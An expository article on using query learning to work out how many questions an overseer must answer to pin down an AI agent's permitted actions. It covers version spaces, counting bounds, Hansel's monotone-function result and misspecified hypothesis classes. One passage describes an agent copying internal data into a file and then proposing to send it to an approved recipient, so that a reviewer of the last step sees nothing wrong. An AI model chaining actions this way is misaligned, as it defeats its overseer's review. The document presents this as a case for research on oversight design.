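# How many human queries are needed to pin down an AI system's permissible actions

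## What is asked, of whom, and what counts as an answer

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It sends emails, edits files, books travel and pays bills. The person would readily approve some of these actions and would never accept others. The agent has to find out which are which, and one way is to ask. Query learning, a part of theoretical computer science that developed in the 1980s, studies how many questions a learner needs to ask a teacher to identify an unknown rule. Here the learner is the AI system, the rule determines what the system may do, and the teacher is the overseer, the person who answers the questions.

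A useful number of questions lies somewhere between none and one per action. A manufacturer cannot write one fixed rule for everyone, because people want different things. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, gives the example of a policy under which an agent may send passport details only to recognised airlines. That policy is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist service, and too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details. Asking about every action fails too, because constant interruptions are incompatible with the automation that agents are meant to provide, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out.

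### Cases, labels and the person who answers

A question to the overseer is about a case, which is a description of an action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 cases written to test when AI models check with the user. Each consists of an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and most come in pairs that differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user wants the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. A sensible user might approve the first but not the second.

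Suppose four yes/no risk attributes describe each action of an office AI assistant: whether it goes outside the firm, cannot be undone, spends money, or uses personal data. This gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of action. For instance, emailing a price list to a client goes outside the firm and cannot be undone, but spends no money and uses no personal data. An action that spends money also has an amount between 0 and 1,000 pounds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses similar categories, chosen for people with no software background: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

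A permission rule is a function that labels each case as allowed or forbidden. The overseer's true rule is the target, and its dividing line between allowed and forbidden actions is the action boundary. For the office assistant, the target specifies which of the 16 kinds of action are allowed and a payment limit, which is the most the assistant may spend at once. The assistant may make a payment only if the overseer allows that kind of action and the amount is within the limit.

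An overseer who cannot write the target down can often still judge individual cases, and many of the methods require only that. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives an everyday example. A restaurant owner wants to learn a customer's taste using as few samples as possible. She offers samples that differ in how sweet, sour, salty or greasy they are, and notes the customer's reactions.

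The description must contain everything the label depends on, which can include earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can copy data that the user wanted to keep internal into a file, and then propose sending that file to an approved recipient. Anyone who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

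If an overseer's yes means only "go ahead this once", the system still has to ask about tomorrow's emails. A yes settles later cases only if it lets the assistant take any action that fits the description, now or later, without asking again. Real answers are often narrower or vaguer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may approve actions because they are tired.

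A refusal leaves similar doubts. Suppose the overseer turns down a payment of 400 pounds to an outside supplier. Perhaps 400 pounds is too much, or perhaps the assistant should not pay outside suppliers at all. In the formal model, the answer eliminates only rules that would have allowed this payment, so both explanations remain possible. A system that assumes one of them is adding a guess to what the overseer told it.

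Many products also offer a third reply. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner found three settings for each permission in Anthropic's Claude chatbot: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Yan gave 35 participants a similar choice of "allow", "never" or "ask" for each of the four categories, and they picked "ask" for 114 of the 140 resulting rules. In query-learning terms, "ask" is not a label, because the overseer has postponed the decision and the system learns nothing about the boundary. The large number of "ask" replies may mean that the categories were too coarse, each containing some actions the person would allow and some they would forbid.

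Agents also ask questions that have nothing to do with permission. For example, an agent that finds two files with the same name may ask which one the user means. Pochampally scores such requests for information separately from requests for approval. The counts here include only requests for approval.

### Asking about one action or about a whole rule

The basic model comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). It begins with a hypothesis class, C, the set of permission rules that the system considers possible before it asks anything. In a small example that ignores the payment limit, the overseer has a list of attributes in mind and forbids every action that has at least one of them. Each of the four attributes is either on the list or off it, so C contains 16 rules. The most permissive rule has an empty list and allows every action. The strictest lists all four attributes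 and allows only actions that have none of them.

As answers come in, the system strikes out every rule that disagrees with one of them. The rules that remain form the version space, a term that goes back to Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, who discussed it in connection with a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. In symbols, after the overseer has given labels y₁, …, yₖ to cases x₁, …, xₖ, the version space is

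V = { f in C : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to k }.

When V has shrunk to a single rule, the system has found the target, provided the target was in C to begin with.

A membership query asks the overseer for the label of one case. For example, "May the assistant email the price list to a client? The message leaves the firm and cannot be recalled, but it costs nothing and contains no personal data." If the answer is yes, neither "goes outside the firm" nor "cannot be undone" is on the list, and only 4 of the 16 rules remain. If the answer is no, at least one of the two is on the list, and 12 rules remain, so a no narrows the possibilities much less than a yes. Whichever questions are asked, k yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 2ᵏ rules.

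An equivalence query asks the overseer whether a complete rule is correct, for example, "The assistant will refuse anything that spends money or uses personal data, and will do everything else. Is that right? If not, name one action that this rule gets wrong." The overseer might reply that the rule is wrong because the assistant must not wipe the shared drive. Wiping the drive cannot be undone but has none of the other three attributes, so "cannot be undone" must be on the list. The overseer could also have named an action that the proposed rule forbids and the target rule allows, such as looking up a colleague's phone number. Any action on which the two rules differ is a valid counterexample, and in Angluin's model a method must succeed whichever one the overseer gives.

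Angluin illustrates both queries with poker. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one particular hand beats another, say a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the reply is no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the whole set, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The reply is again no, and the same two hands can serve as the counterexample, because a pair of twos fits the description but loses to a pair of jacks.

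Equivalence queries are much harder for a person to answer than membership queries. To answer the membership query about the price list, the overseer thinks about one email. To answer yes to an equivalence query, they must be sure that the proposed rule matches their own judgement on all 16 kinds of action, and on every amount once the payment limit is included again. Angluin doubted that a domain expert would answer equivalence queries correctly and suggested testing the proposed rule on randomly drawn cases as a practical substitute. She also saw a problem with membership queries, since a system learning to recognise tumours would have to fabricate a convincing X-ray for every question. The office assistant has less difficulty because a sentence or two can describe most of its cases.

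### How much the system needs to know

The number of questions depends heavily on what the system needs to learn from the answers. For example, in another small class, the overseer objects to exactly one of the 16 kinds of action, and the system does not know which. Angluin treats the general form of this class, with n yes/no attributes and 2ⁿ kinds of action.

Exact identification means that the system's final rule must match the target on every case. Here that takes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 questions at worst, because each membership query rules out only one candidate as long as the overseer keeps answering "allowed", whatever order the system asks in. Equivalence queries are no faster if the system may propose only rules from the class. When it proposes a kind as the forbidden one, the overseer can reply that this kind is allowed, which again rules out only one candidate.

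Approximate identification lets the learned rule be wrong on a small share of actions. Angluin takes the definition from Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. Actions turn up with certain frequencies, and the distance d(h, f) between the learned rule h and the target f is the probability that the next action gets different labels from the two. The system picks a tolerance ε and a failure chance δ and has to ensure that

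Pr[ d(h, f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learned rule has at least a 99% chance of mislabelling no more than 5% of the assistant's actions. Meeting this standard can take far fewer questions than exact identification. With 20 attributes instead of four, identifying the one forbidden kind exactly takes up to 1,048,575 questions. For a fixed ε and δ, the number of randomly drawn, labelled actions that suffices grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, however common or rare each kind is.

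The saving comes from tolerating errors, which may be the wrong trade for an overseer. In the earlier example with four attributes, suppose that all 16 kinds are equally common. If the system picks a kind blindly and declares it the forbidden one, it mislabels at most two kinds, or 12.5% of actions. That is within a tolerance of 0.15, so the system succeeds without asking anything. The tolerance measures how often the rule is wrong, not how bad the mistakes are, so a small ε offers little protection if the forbidden kind could ruin the firm.

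Often the system can pursue an even easier goal and learn only enough to act. If the day's work involves three kinds of action, the system needs at most three questions and can leave the other thirteen kinds unexplored. It can also skip a question whenever every rule left in the version space gives the pending action the same label. The system may therefore never take an action the target forbids, even if it never learns the target itself.

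These are all worst-case figures, so they hold for any target the overseer has, but they can make the job look harder than it usually is. If each of the 16 kinds is equally likely to be the forbidden one, and the system goes through them in turn, it needs (1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15)/16 questions on average, or about 8.4 instead of 15. That average depends on the assumption that all kinds are equally likely. A system that shuffles the order at random gets the same 8.4 for every target, because the average is now over its own shuffles. Bshouty uses this second kind of average for randomised methods that always end with the right answer.

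### What the first counts take for granted

The simplest results hold under assumptions that rarely all hold in an office. Later results drop them, usually at the cost of more questions.

The target has to be in C. Angluin assumes that it is, while calling the choice of description language crucial. If the assumption fails, truthful answers can mislead the system without any visible sign of error. Suppose the system works with the class of attribute lists, but the overseer forbids personal data only when it goes outside the firm. The overseer truthfully says yes to sending personal data inside the firm, and yes to an outside email with no personal data. The system then crosses both attributes off the list and concludes that it may send personal data outside the firm, which the overseer forbids.

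Every answer has to match the target. Bshouty's title states this assumption in the phrase "honest teacher", and Angluin ends by conceding that real answers will contain errors, some random and some from consistent ignorance or bias.

The target also has to stay the same during the questioning and for as long afterwards as the system relies on the answers. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that turn a user's decisions into standing policy, with no way for users to reverse it if they change their minds.

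Finally, there has to be one overseer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, which can conflict and therefore need a chain of command. The office assistant could face the same situation with an employee, a manager and the firm's data protection officer. If they disagree about the price list, the assistant has three targets to learn, and somebody has to decide whose answer counts before asking how many answers the assistant needs.

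## Choosing the set of rules the boundary may belong to

Someone has to choose the hypothesis class before the system asks anything. This choice usually affects the number of questions more than any later decision, because it sets a minimum that no questioning strategy can go below. For the office assistant's four attributes, three reasonable classes have minimums of 16, 8 and 4 questions. With ten attributes, the minimum is 1,024 for the widest class and 10 for the narrowest.

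### The counting bound

A yes/no question splits the version space into the rules that predict a yes and the rules that predict a no. One of these groups contains at least half of the rules, and in the worst case the target is in it. So at least |C|/2 rules can remain after one answer, |C|/4 after two, and |C|/2ᵏ after k. The system has identified the target only when a single rule remains, which requires

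k ≥ log₂|C|.

Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* represents any questioning strategy as a tree. Each question is a fork with one branch per answer, and each rule in C sits at the end of a branch. A tree with at most k forks on any path has at most 2ᵏ ends, so it can hold at most 2ᵏ rules. This bound holds even if the system chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the tree already allows for that.

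The bound applies to one-bit answers. An overseer who rejects a proposed rule and names a counterexample gives the system more than one bit.

### Three classes for the office assistant

The widest class contains every possible rule. The overseer may allow or forbid each of the 16 kinds of action independently, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Identifying the right one takes at least 16 questions, and asking once about each kind is enough. The order makes no difference, because an answer about one kind gives no information about the others. Half of the remaining rules always allow any kind the system has not asked about, and half forbid it.

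In a narrower class of rules, added risk never turns a forbidden action into an allowed one. If the overseer forbids emailing the price list to a client, they also forbid emailing a similar list that contains personal data. With two attributes, A and B, 6 of the 16 possible rules meet this condition: forbid everything, forbid nothing, forbid whatever has A, forbid whatever has B, forbid whatever has either, and forbid only what has both. With four attributes, 168 rules meet it. Since log₂ 168 is about 7.4, the system needs at least 8 questions.

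The narrowest class is the one from Section 1, in which the overseer has a secret list of forbidden attributes. It contains 16 rules, so the system needs at least 4 questions. Four are enough because, for each attribute, the system can ask about one action that has only that attribute.

| Class | Rules with four attributes | Minimum questions, four attributes | Minimum questions, ten attributes |
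|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule at all | 65,536 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Added risk never makes an action allowed | 168 | 8 | at least 252 |
| Forbidden if any attribute on a secret list is present | 16 | 4 | 10 |

Ten attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of action, so the widest class has 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, but there are only 1,024 possible secret lists. At ten seconds an answer, the overseer would need nearly three hours for the widest class and less than two minutes for the lists. The figure of 252 for the middle class is the number of kinds of action that have exactly five of the ten attributes. None of these has all the risks of another plus more, so the overseer can label them in any combination without breaking the assumption.

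Finding the payment limit adds to these counts. If the limit is a whole number of pounds from 0 to 1,000, it has 1,001 possible values, so finding it takes at least 10 questions. If it is set in steps of 50 pounds, it has only 21 possible values, and the minimum falls to 5. Dasgupta uses cut-offs on a scale as the example of the ideal case, because a system can reach the minimum by repeatedly halving the range.

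Other classes come nowhere near it. The class from Section 1 in which the overseer objects to exactly one kind of action also has 16 rules, but it takes 15 questions. Adding the rule that forbids nothing raises this to 16, as many as the class of all 65,536 rules takes, because the system must ask about every kind of action before it can conclude that none is forbidden. Dasgupta found the same problem in an ordinary class, the rules that separate points in a plane with a straight line. If the points lie on a circle, a line can cut off any one of them, so some targets require a question about every point. If all these rules are equally likely, though, the average number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

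A small class therefore helps only if its rules disagree enough for each answer to rule out many of them. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* compares the ideal case, in which each answer eliminates half the remaining candidates, to the game of twenty questions. Its example is a program that predicts whether a person will enjoy a sport on a given day. Six attributes, such as the sky and the wind, give 96 kinds of day and 2⁹⁶ possible rules. The program considers only the 973 rules that require a particular combination of values, for instance a sunny sky and a strong wind. This lowers the minimum from 96 questions to 10.

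The restriction also lets a system predict labels it has never seen. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a program that learns which articles a user reads. Four yes/no features describe each article: whether it is about crime, academic, local, or about music. The program allows only rules under which the user reads every article with some fixed combination of features. After five articles, two rules remain: the user reads all crime articles, or all crime articles that are not local. These rules agree on 12 of the 16 kinds of article, so the program can already predict those 12. If it had allowed every possible rule, it could have predicted only the kinds it had seen.

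### Keeping a policy up to date as a firm grows

In a real office the list of cases keeps growing as the firm hires people, buys equipment and signs up suppliers. Zhang and Fong (2024), in *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework*, used query learning to measure how much work this creates for the administrator who decides who may access what. In their model, the administrator is the learner, the current policy is the hypothesis, and the target is a table of permissions for every person and device that will ever join the organisation.

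The model has three kinds of query. The first introduces a new entity, such as an employee or printer. The second, called a membership query, settles a single permission, such as whether the employee may use the printer, and represents the administrator's effort in thinking it through. Strategies are measured by the number of membership queries they use. The third deploys the current policy and returns every request it wrongly grants or denies. The "teacher" who answers the queries represents reality, including complaints from staff and the administrator's own deliberation.

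Suppose there are n entities and k access rights, such as read, edit and delete. A table that covers every pair has kn² yes/no entries, so the counting bound for arbitrary tables is kn². Zhang and Fong's "Tireless Learner" asks about every entry and pays exactly that. Their "Conservative Learner" assumes that entities fall into m groups with identical permissions, and that each newcomer belongs to a group it already knows until errors show otherwise. Placing a newcomer takes at most m − 1 questions, so the total is at most

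k + (n − 1)(m − 1).

For 100 entities, 3 rights and 5 groups, this is at most 399 questions instead of 30,000.

The Tireless Learner also summarises its finished table into groups, but only after asking the full number of questions. A narrow class of rules saves questions only if the system uses it while asking.

Relying on it leads to mistakes. Zhang and Fong prove that the Conservative Learner makes at most k(2n + 1)(m − 1) errors, or 2,412 in the same example, and only when an entity from a new group arrives. If all groups are equally likely, it takes m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) arrivals on average to see every group, or about 11 for five groups, and the learner makes no errors after that. The learner also gets information from the error reports, but the model does not count them against it. That may be reasonable if an error means that an employee cannot open a folder for an hour, but for an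 AI assistant, some errors would be forbidden actions it has already taken.

### When the target is not in the class

As Section 1 showed, truthful answers can lead to a wrong rule when the target is outside the class. That rule can be wrong about most kinds of action. Suppose the system assumes that the rule is a secret list, but the overseer forbids only actions with two or more of the four attributes. The system asks its four questions, each about an action with one attribute, and the overseer says yes each time. The system crosses all four attributes off the list and concludes that it may do anything. It is wrong about 11 of the 16 kinds of action, all of which the overseer forbids.

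One more question, about emailing the price list to a client, would have exposed the problem. This overseer would say no because the action combines two risks. No secret list would then fit all five answers, so the version space would be empty. But the system has no reason to ask, since its only remaining rule already allows the email. A system that skips every question whose answer it can predict will also skip the questions that could reveal a wrong class. Asking about a few randomly chosen actions would restore some protection against this error.

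The overseer's actual rule is one of the 168 in the middle class. The same four answers are consistent with 114 of those rules, so the system could detect that it had not finished.

In the textbook example about articles, the failure becomes apparent without a separate check. If the user reads a music article unrelated to crime, neither of the two remaining rules fits, so the version space is empty.

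An empty version space proves that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. As *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* explains, one example mislabelled by the overseer eliminates the target, and later answers may then eliminate everything else. The version space can also become empty because the designer chose the wrong class of rules. Robots that learn from physical corrections face a similar ambiguity, and *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves resolving it to future work.

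The system still has to act until someone widens the class. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) recommends that a robot fall back on a safe baseline policy when it sees a person make a choice its model had treated as impossible. The office assistant could similarly go back to asking before every action. It can keep the answers it already has, since an honest answer about a case remains true whichever class is used.

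### Who picks the attributes

Even the class of all 65,536 rules can be too narrow, because it contains only rules about the four attributes. Suppose the overseer lets the assistant email the price list to a client but not to a competitor. The two emails match on all four attributes, so every rule in the class gives them the same label, and the two answers leave the version space empty. If the system asks only about the client, it will later send the list to the competitor too.

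In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a relevant attribute is missing. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's hypotheses covered distance from the table and from a laptop, but not from a person. The robot also estimated how well its hypotheses explained the movements. In one set-up, none explained them well, and the robot correctly assigned low confidence to all of them.

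With a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these movements, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. If every outside recipient the office assistant asked about happened to be a competitor, it could make the same mistake and conclude that the overseer objects to all outside email.

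In a further study by Bobu and colleagues, another 12 people corrected the robot while it moved. When the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, it ended up closer to the intended behaviour if it discounted corrections that it could not explain. When it had the feature, discounting worked about as well as the standard method. Discounting reduced the error but did not supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer class of hypotheses makes this kind of failure harder to detect, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single input, so the robot may need many more inputs before no hypothesis fits them all.

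Designers could list more attributes to be safe, but the number of extra questions this requires depends on the form of the rules. A fifth attribute, such as "the recipient is a competitor", raises the minimum from 16 to 32 questions for the class of all rules. If added risk never makes an action allowed, the fifth attribute brings the number of possible rules to 7,581 and raises the minimum from 8 to 13. For secret lists the minimum rises only from 4 to 5, so a designer who uses lists can include attributes that may turn out not to matter without adding many questions.

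The overseer often does not help draw up the list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) names three sources of features for robots: designers write them by hand, the system learns them, or a language model extracts them from a task description. The paper's method starts from a given set of features and uses a language model to estimate which are irrelevant. It then directs questions to the relevant features that the person's earlier demonstrations covered poorly. In simulation, it outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method makes a long list easier to use, but it cannot add features missing from the list.

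A list that is complete today may become incomplete later. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* notes that agents routinely encounter new types of data as people find new uses for the agents. Its proposed system draws on the choices of similar users and has a language model judge the new types without retraining. Nobody can list the rules such a system might arrive at, so there is no |C| from which to calculate a minimum number of questions.

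## Asking about one action at a time

A system that asks membership queries has to decide which action to ask about next. If the hypothesis class is small enough to list, it can use a simple procedure:

1. List every rule that agrees with the answers so far.
2. For each possible action, count how many of these rules allow it and how many forbid it.
3. Ask about the action for which the two counts are closest.
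4. Delete the rules that disagree with the answer.
5. Repeat until one rule remains.

This is generalised binary search, also called the greedy strategy because it picks the question that best splits the rules now, without planning ahead.

### Halving lists and limits

Suppose the overseer forbids anything that spends money or uses personal data, and the system knows only that the rule is a secret list of forbidden attributes. Eight of the 16 possible lists include "goes outside the firm", so half forbid an action with only that attribute and half permit it. The price-list email also cannot be undone, so 12 lists forbid it and four permit it. The system therefore starts with actions that have one attribute each, because either answer then rules out half the lists.

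| May the assistant... | Attribute | Answer | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|
| share a brochure with a client through a link it can withdraw? | goes outside the firm | yes | 8 |
| permanently delete an old draft? | cannot be undone | yes | 4 |
| book an in-house meeting room for 10 pounds, with free cancellation? | spends money | no | 2 |
| look up a colleague's phone number? | uses personal data | no | 1 |

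Actions with exactly one attribute can be hard to find, but the system does not always need them. After the human says yes to the brochure, the price-list email splits the remaining eight lists 4 to 4, because "cannot be undone" is its only attribute still in doubt. Asking about the email would then be as useful as asking about the old draft.

For a payment limit, the even split is bisection. A limit set in steps of 10 pounds, from 0 to 1,000, has 101 possible values. If the true limit is 380 pounds, the system asks about 500 (no), 250 (yes), 370 (yes), 430 (no), 400 (no), 380 (yes) and 390 (no). The number of possible limits falls from 101 to 50, 25, 13, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Seven questions are enough for any limit on this scale, whereas going up 10 pounds at a time could take 100 questions.

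A refusal gives information about the limit only if the payment is acceptable in every other way. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) deals with this in a worked example about a buyer choosing among 14 second-hand cars. To find the highest acceptable price, the questioner describes imaginary cars whose other features are just good enough for the verdict to depend on price alone. The buyer accepts such a car at 17,500 euros, rejects it at 18,250 and accepts it at 17,875. The questions stop there because none of the 14 cars is priced between 17,875 and 18,250 euros.

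The office assistant can do the same by first asking about a payment of 10 pounds. If the overseer refuses, either spending money is on the list or the limit is zero, and in both cases the assistant must not make any payments. If the overseer agrees, the assistant can find the limit with at most seven more questions. Finding both the list and the limit takes at most 11 questions, which the overseer can answer in under two minutes at ten seconds each.

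### When risk only adds up

For the 168 rules under which added risk never makes an action allowed, some questions give a more even split than others. Ersek Uyanık worked out by hand how to question someone about rules of this form. The best opening question is about an action with exactly two attributes, such as the price-list email, because 84 of the rules allow it and 84 forbid it. Asking about an action with one attribute splits the rules 148 to 20, and asking about an action with none or all four splits them 167 to 1.

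If the overseer forbids the email, a good next question is about an action that spends money and uses personal data but has neither of the email's attributes. If the overseer forbids this action too, 48 rules remain, and if the overseer allows it, 36 remain. In the second case, the next two questions can each halve the number of rules, to 18 and then 9, and two to four more questions identify the right one. If all 168 rules are equally likely, the best strategy takes 7.65 questions on average, and always between 6 and 10.

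No strategy can guarantee fewer than 10. Hansel proved the general result in 1966. For n attributes, the number of questions needed in the worst case is exactly

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. This gives 6 + 4 = 10 questions for four attributes, 20 for five, 35 for six and 252 + 210 = 462 for ten. At ten seconds an answer, 462 questions take 77 minutes. The counting arguments in Section 2 gave only the lower bounds of 8 for four attributes and 252 for ten.

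To see why the system may need all 10, suppose the overseer allows actions with up to two of the four attributes and forbids those with three or more. Six kinds of action have exactly two attributes. The overseer could have forbidden any one of them without changing any other label or breaking the assumption about added risk, so the system has to ask about each of the six. The overseer could also have allowed any one of the four kinds with exactly three attributes, so those take four more questions.

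Hansel also showed that 10 queries are enough. He arranged the 16 kinds of action in six chains, in which each kind has all the attributes of the one before it and one more. Along a chain, the label can change only once, from allowed to forbidden. Two chains have one kind, three have three, and one has five. The system works through the chains from shortest to longest.

The chains fit together so that answers about shorter ones leave at most two kinds open in each longer one. For example, suppose a chain contains these three kinds in a row:

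- goes outside the firm
- goes outside the firm and cannot be undone
- goes outside the firm, cannot be undone and spends money

A shorter chain then contains the kind that goes outside the firm and spends money. If the overseer forbids that kind, they also forbid the riskiest of the three above. If they allow it, they also allow the least risky, so three neighbouring kinds are never all open at once. The system therefore needs one question for each of the two single-kind chains and at most two for each of the other four, for a total of at most 2 + 8 = 10.

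*Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions* (Kurz, 2014) criticizes Hansel's method because, although it is best in the worst case, it can be wasteful when the rule being learned is simple. Kurz's example is a computer that crashes when certain programs run together, where starting another program never prevents a crash. If an overseer allows everything, one question about an action with all the risk attributes would be enough to establish this, but with ten attributes Hansel's method asks at least 252 questions.

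Kurz points to Gainanov's alternative, which looks for one forbidden combination at a time. Suppose an overseer considering ten attributes forbids only actions that both use personal data and go outside the firm. The system asks about an action with all ten attributes, and the overseer says no. It then tries removing each attribute in turn, and puts it back if the overseer would allow the action without it. After these 11 questions, only the forbidden pair is left. Two more questions, about the riskiest action without personal data and the riskiest action that stays inside the firm, confirm that nothing else is forbidden, for a total of 13 questions instead of hundreds.

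For every rule, Gainanov's method needs at most n + 1 times the smallest number of questions that could establish that rule. But most rules in the class are complicated, so Kurz's argument matters mainly if overseers tend to have simple ones. That seems plausible for policies that people keep in memory. The car buyer in Ersek Uyanık's example insists on a good price, at least one good performance figure and at least one good safety rating. A program based on Hansel's chains needed 20 questions to identify this rule, the most possible for five criteria, while another program in the thesis needed 12.

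### One forbidden action among many

Aiming for an even split helps little when every question splits the rules unevenly. If the overseer forbids exactly one of N kinds of action, each question separates one rule from all the others, which leads to the count of N − 1 questions given in Section 1. To prove that no strategy can do better, Angluin imagines an adversary, an overseer who has not yet decided which kind to forbid.

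The adversary keeps a list of kinds that could still be the forbidden one, starting with all N. Whenever the system asks about a kind, the adversary replies "allowed" and crosses it off, as long as at least two kinds remain. These answers are always consistent, because any kind still on the list could be the forbidden one. Each question removes at most one kind, so the system needs N − 1 questions to get the list down to one. An honest overseer who had forbidden that last kind from the start would have given the same answers, so the system would also have needed N − 1 questions with an honest overseer.

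With ten attributes, the secret lists and the single-exception rules both number 1,024, but the questions they take lie at opposite extremes.

| Class, with ten attributes | Minimum from counting rules | Questions needed at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden if any attribute on a secret list is present | 10 | 10 |
| Added risk never makes an action allowed | at least 252 | 462 |
| Exactly one kind of action is forbidden | 10 | 1,023 |
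| Any rule at all | 1,024 | 1,024 |

An assistant that already knows most of the prohibitions may still need many questions to find the last one. Angluin's general version of the proof covers any N rules that share a core of forbidden actions, provided that no two of them share any other prohibition. Suppose the office assistant already knows that it must not do anything that both spends money and uses personal data, which covers 4 of the 16 kinds of action. If the overseer also forbids exactly one of the other 12, finding it can take 11 questions.

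When prohibitions are rare, a long run of approvals is weak evidence that nothing is forbidden. Suppose the overseer forbids one of 1,024 kinds of action, each equally likely to be the forbidden one, and the system asks about 100 different kinds. There is a 90% chance that the overseer approves all 100.

Assumptions about how risks combine can remove the problem. If added risk never makes a forbidden action allowed, approval of the riskiest action means that all the others are allowed too. But some prohibitions do not follow from any general attribute. If the overseer wants the assistant not to email one particular client out of 200, finding out which one may take 199 questions about individual clients. Asking about batches of actions can shorten the search, as can an overseer who volunteers the exception. Goschin (2012), in *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again*,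 notes that a single example is enough to teach a rule of this kind.

### How far the even split can fall short

Choosing the most even split at each step does not always give the shortest possible questioning, but there is a limit to how much worse it can be. Let T be the number of questions that the best possible strategy needs in the worst case. The greedy strategy never needs more than

T × ln|C|

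questions, where ln is the natural logarithm. Bshouty credits Arkin and colleagues with a bound of this form and Moshkov with the exact factor.

The proof first shows that some question must eliminate at least (|C| − 1)/T rules whichever way the overseer answers. Otherwise, an adversary could answer every question in the way that eliminates fewer rules than that, and at least two rules would remain after T questions, so the best strategy would have failed. The greedy strategy picks a question at least this good. The same reasoning applies to the rules that remain after each answer, so every question eliminates at least a fraction 1/T of the remaining wrong rules. After T × ln|C| questions, fewer than one wrong rule remains, so only the correct rule is left.

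This guarantee is loose for small classes. For the payment limit in steps of 10 pounds, the bound is 32 questions, while bisection needs 7. For the 168 rules in which risk only adds up, the bound is 51, although the assistant has only 16 kinds of action to ask about. The guarantee is useful mainly when there are very many possible actions and a good strategy needs few questions.

It is also about the best that a fast method can offer. Bshouty reports that finding the shortest strategy is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method that runs in time polynomial in the number of rules and the number of actions can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log|C|. Polynomial time can still be far too long, because the procedure has to list the rules. For rules in which risk only adds up, Kurz gives a count of 7,828,354 with six attributes and about 2.4 trillion with seven.

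Ersek Uyanık suggests a shortcut that avoids the list. For each unlabeled kind of action, the system counts how many other unlabeled kinds a no would also rule out (riskier ones, with all of its attributes and more) and how many a yes would also permit (less risky ones, with only some of its attributes). It then asks about the kind for which the smaller of these two counts is largest. Torvik and Triantaphyllou had tested a similar shortcut on every rule with up to five attributes and on samples of rules with up to eleven. According to Ersek Uyanık, they found that it needed slightly fewer questions on average than Hansel's method.

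### Weighted scores

Many people weigh risks against each other instead of checking each one separately. An overseer might accept a large payment that involves no personal data, or a small payment that involves a lot of it. A natural model is a weighted score, in which the overseer multiplies each quantity by a weight, adds the results and forbids any action whose total exceeds a limit.

With only one quantity, this is the same problem as finding the payment limit. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) describes how to label n such cases with at most log₂ n + 2 questions. For 1,000 unpaid invoices, the system asks about the smallest and the largest, then repeatedly about the middle one of those still unlabeled, which takes at most 12 questions in total.

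With two quantities, the saving can disappear. Suppose the assistant has four possible actions, which differ in the size of a payment and the number of people whose records they use. Two overseers each forbid any action that scores more than 9.8. One adds 0.6 to the score for each hundred pounds and 0.8 for each ten records, and the other swaps these weights.

| Payment | Records used | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.8 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.6 |
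|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pounds | 100 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 600 pounds | 80 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 800 pounds | 60 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 pounds | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

One overseer forbids only the 600-pound action, and the other forbids only the 800-pound action. An overseer who cares only about records could forbid just the first action in the table, and one who cares only about money could forbid just the last. With a higher limit, all four would be allowed. Even if the overseer allows the first three actions the system asks about, the fourth could still be forbidden, so the system must ask about all four.

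These actions lie on a curve, like the points on a circle in Dasgupta's example in Section 2. The curve can hold any number of actions, so a thousand of them could take a thousand questions. Angluin's adversary still applies, even though both weights are positive and more risk always counts against an action.

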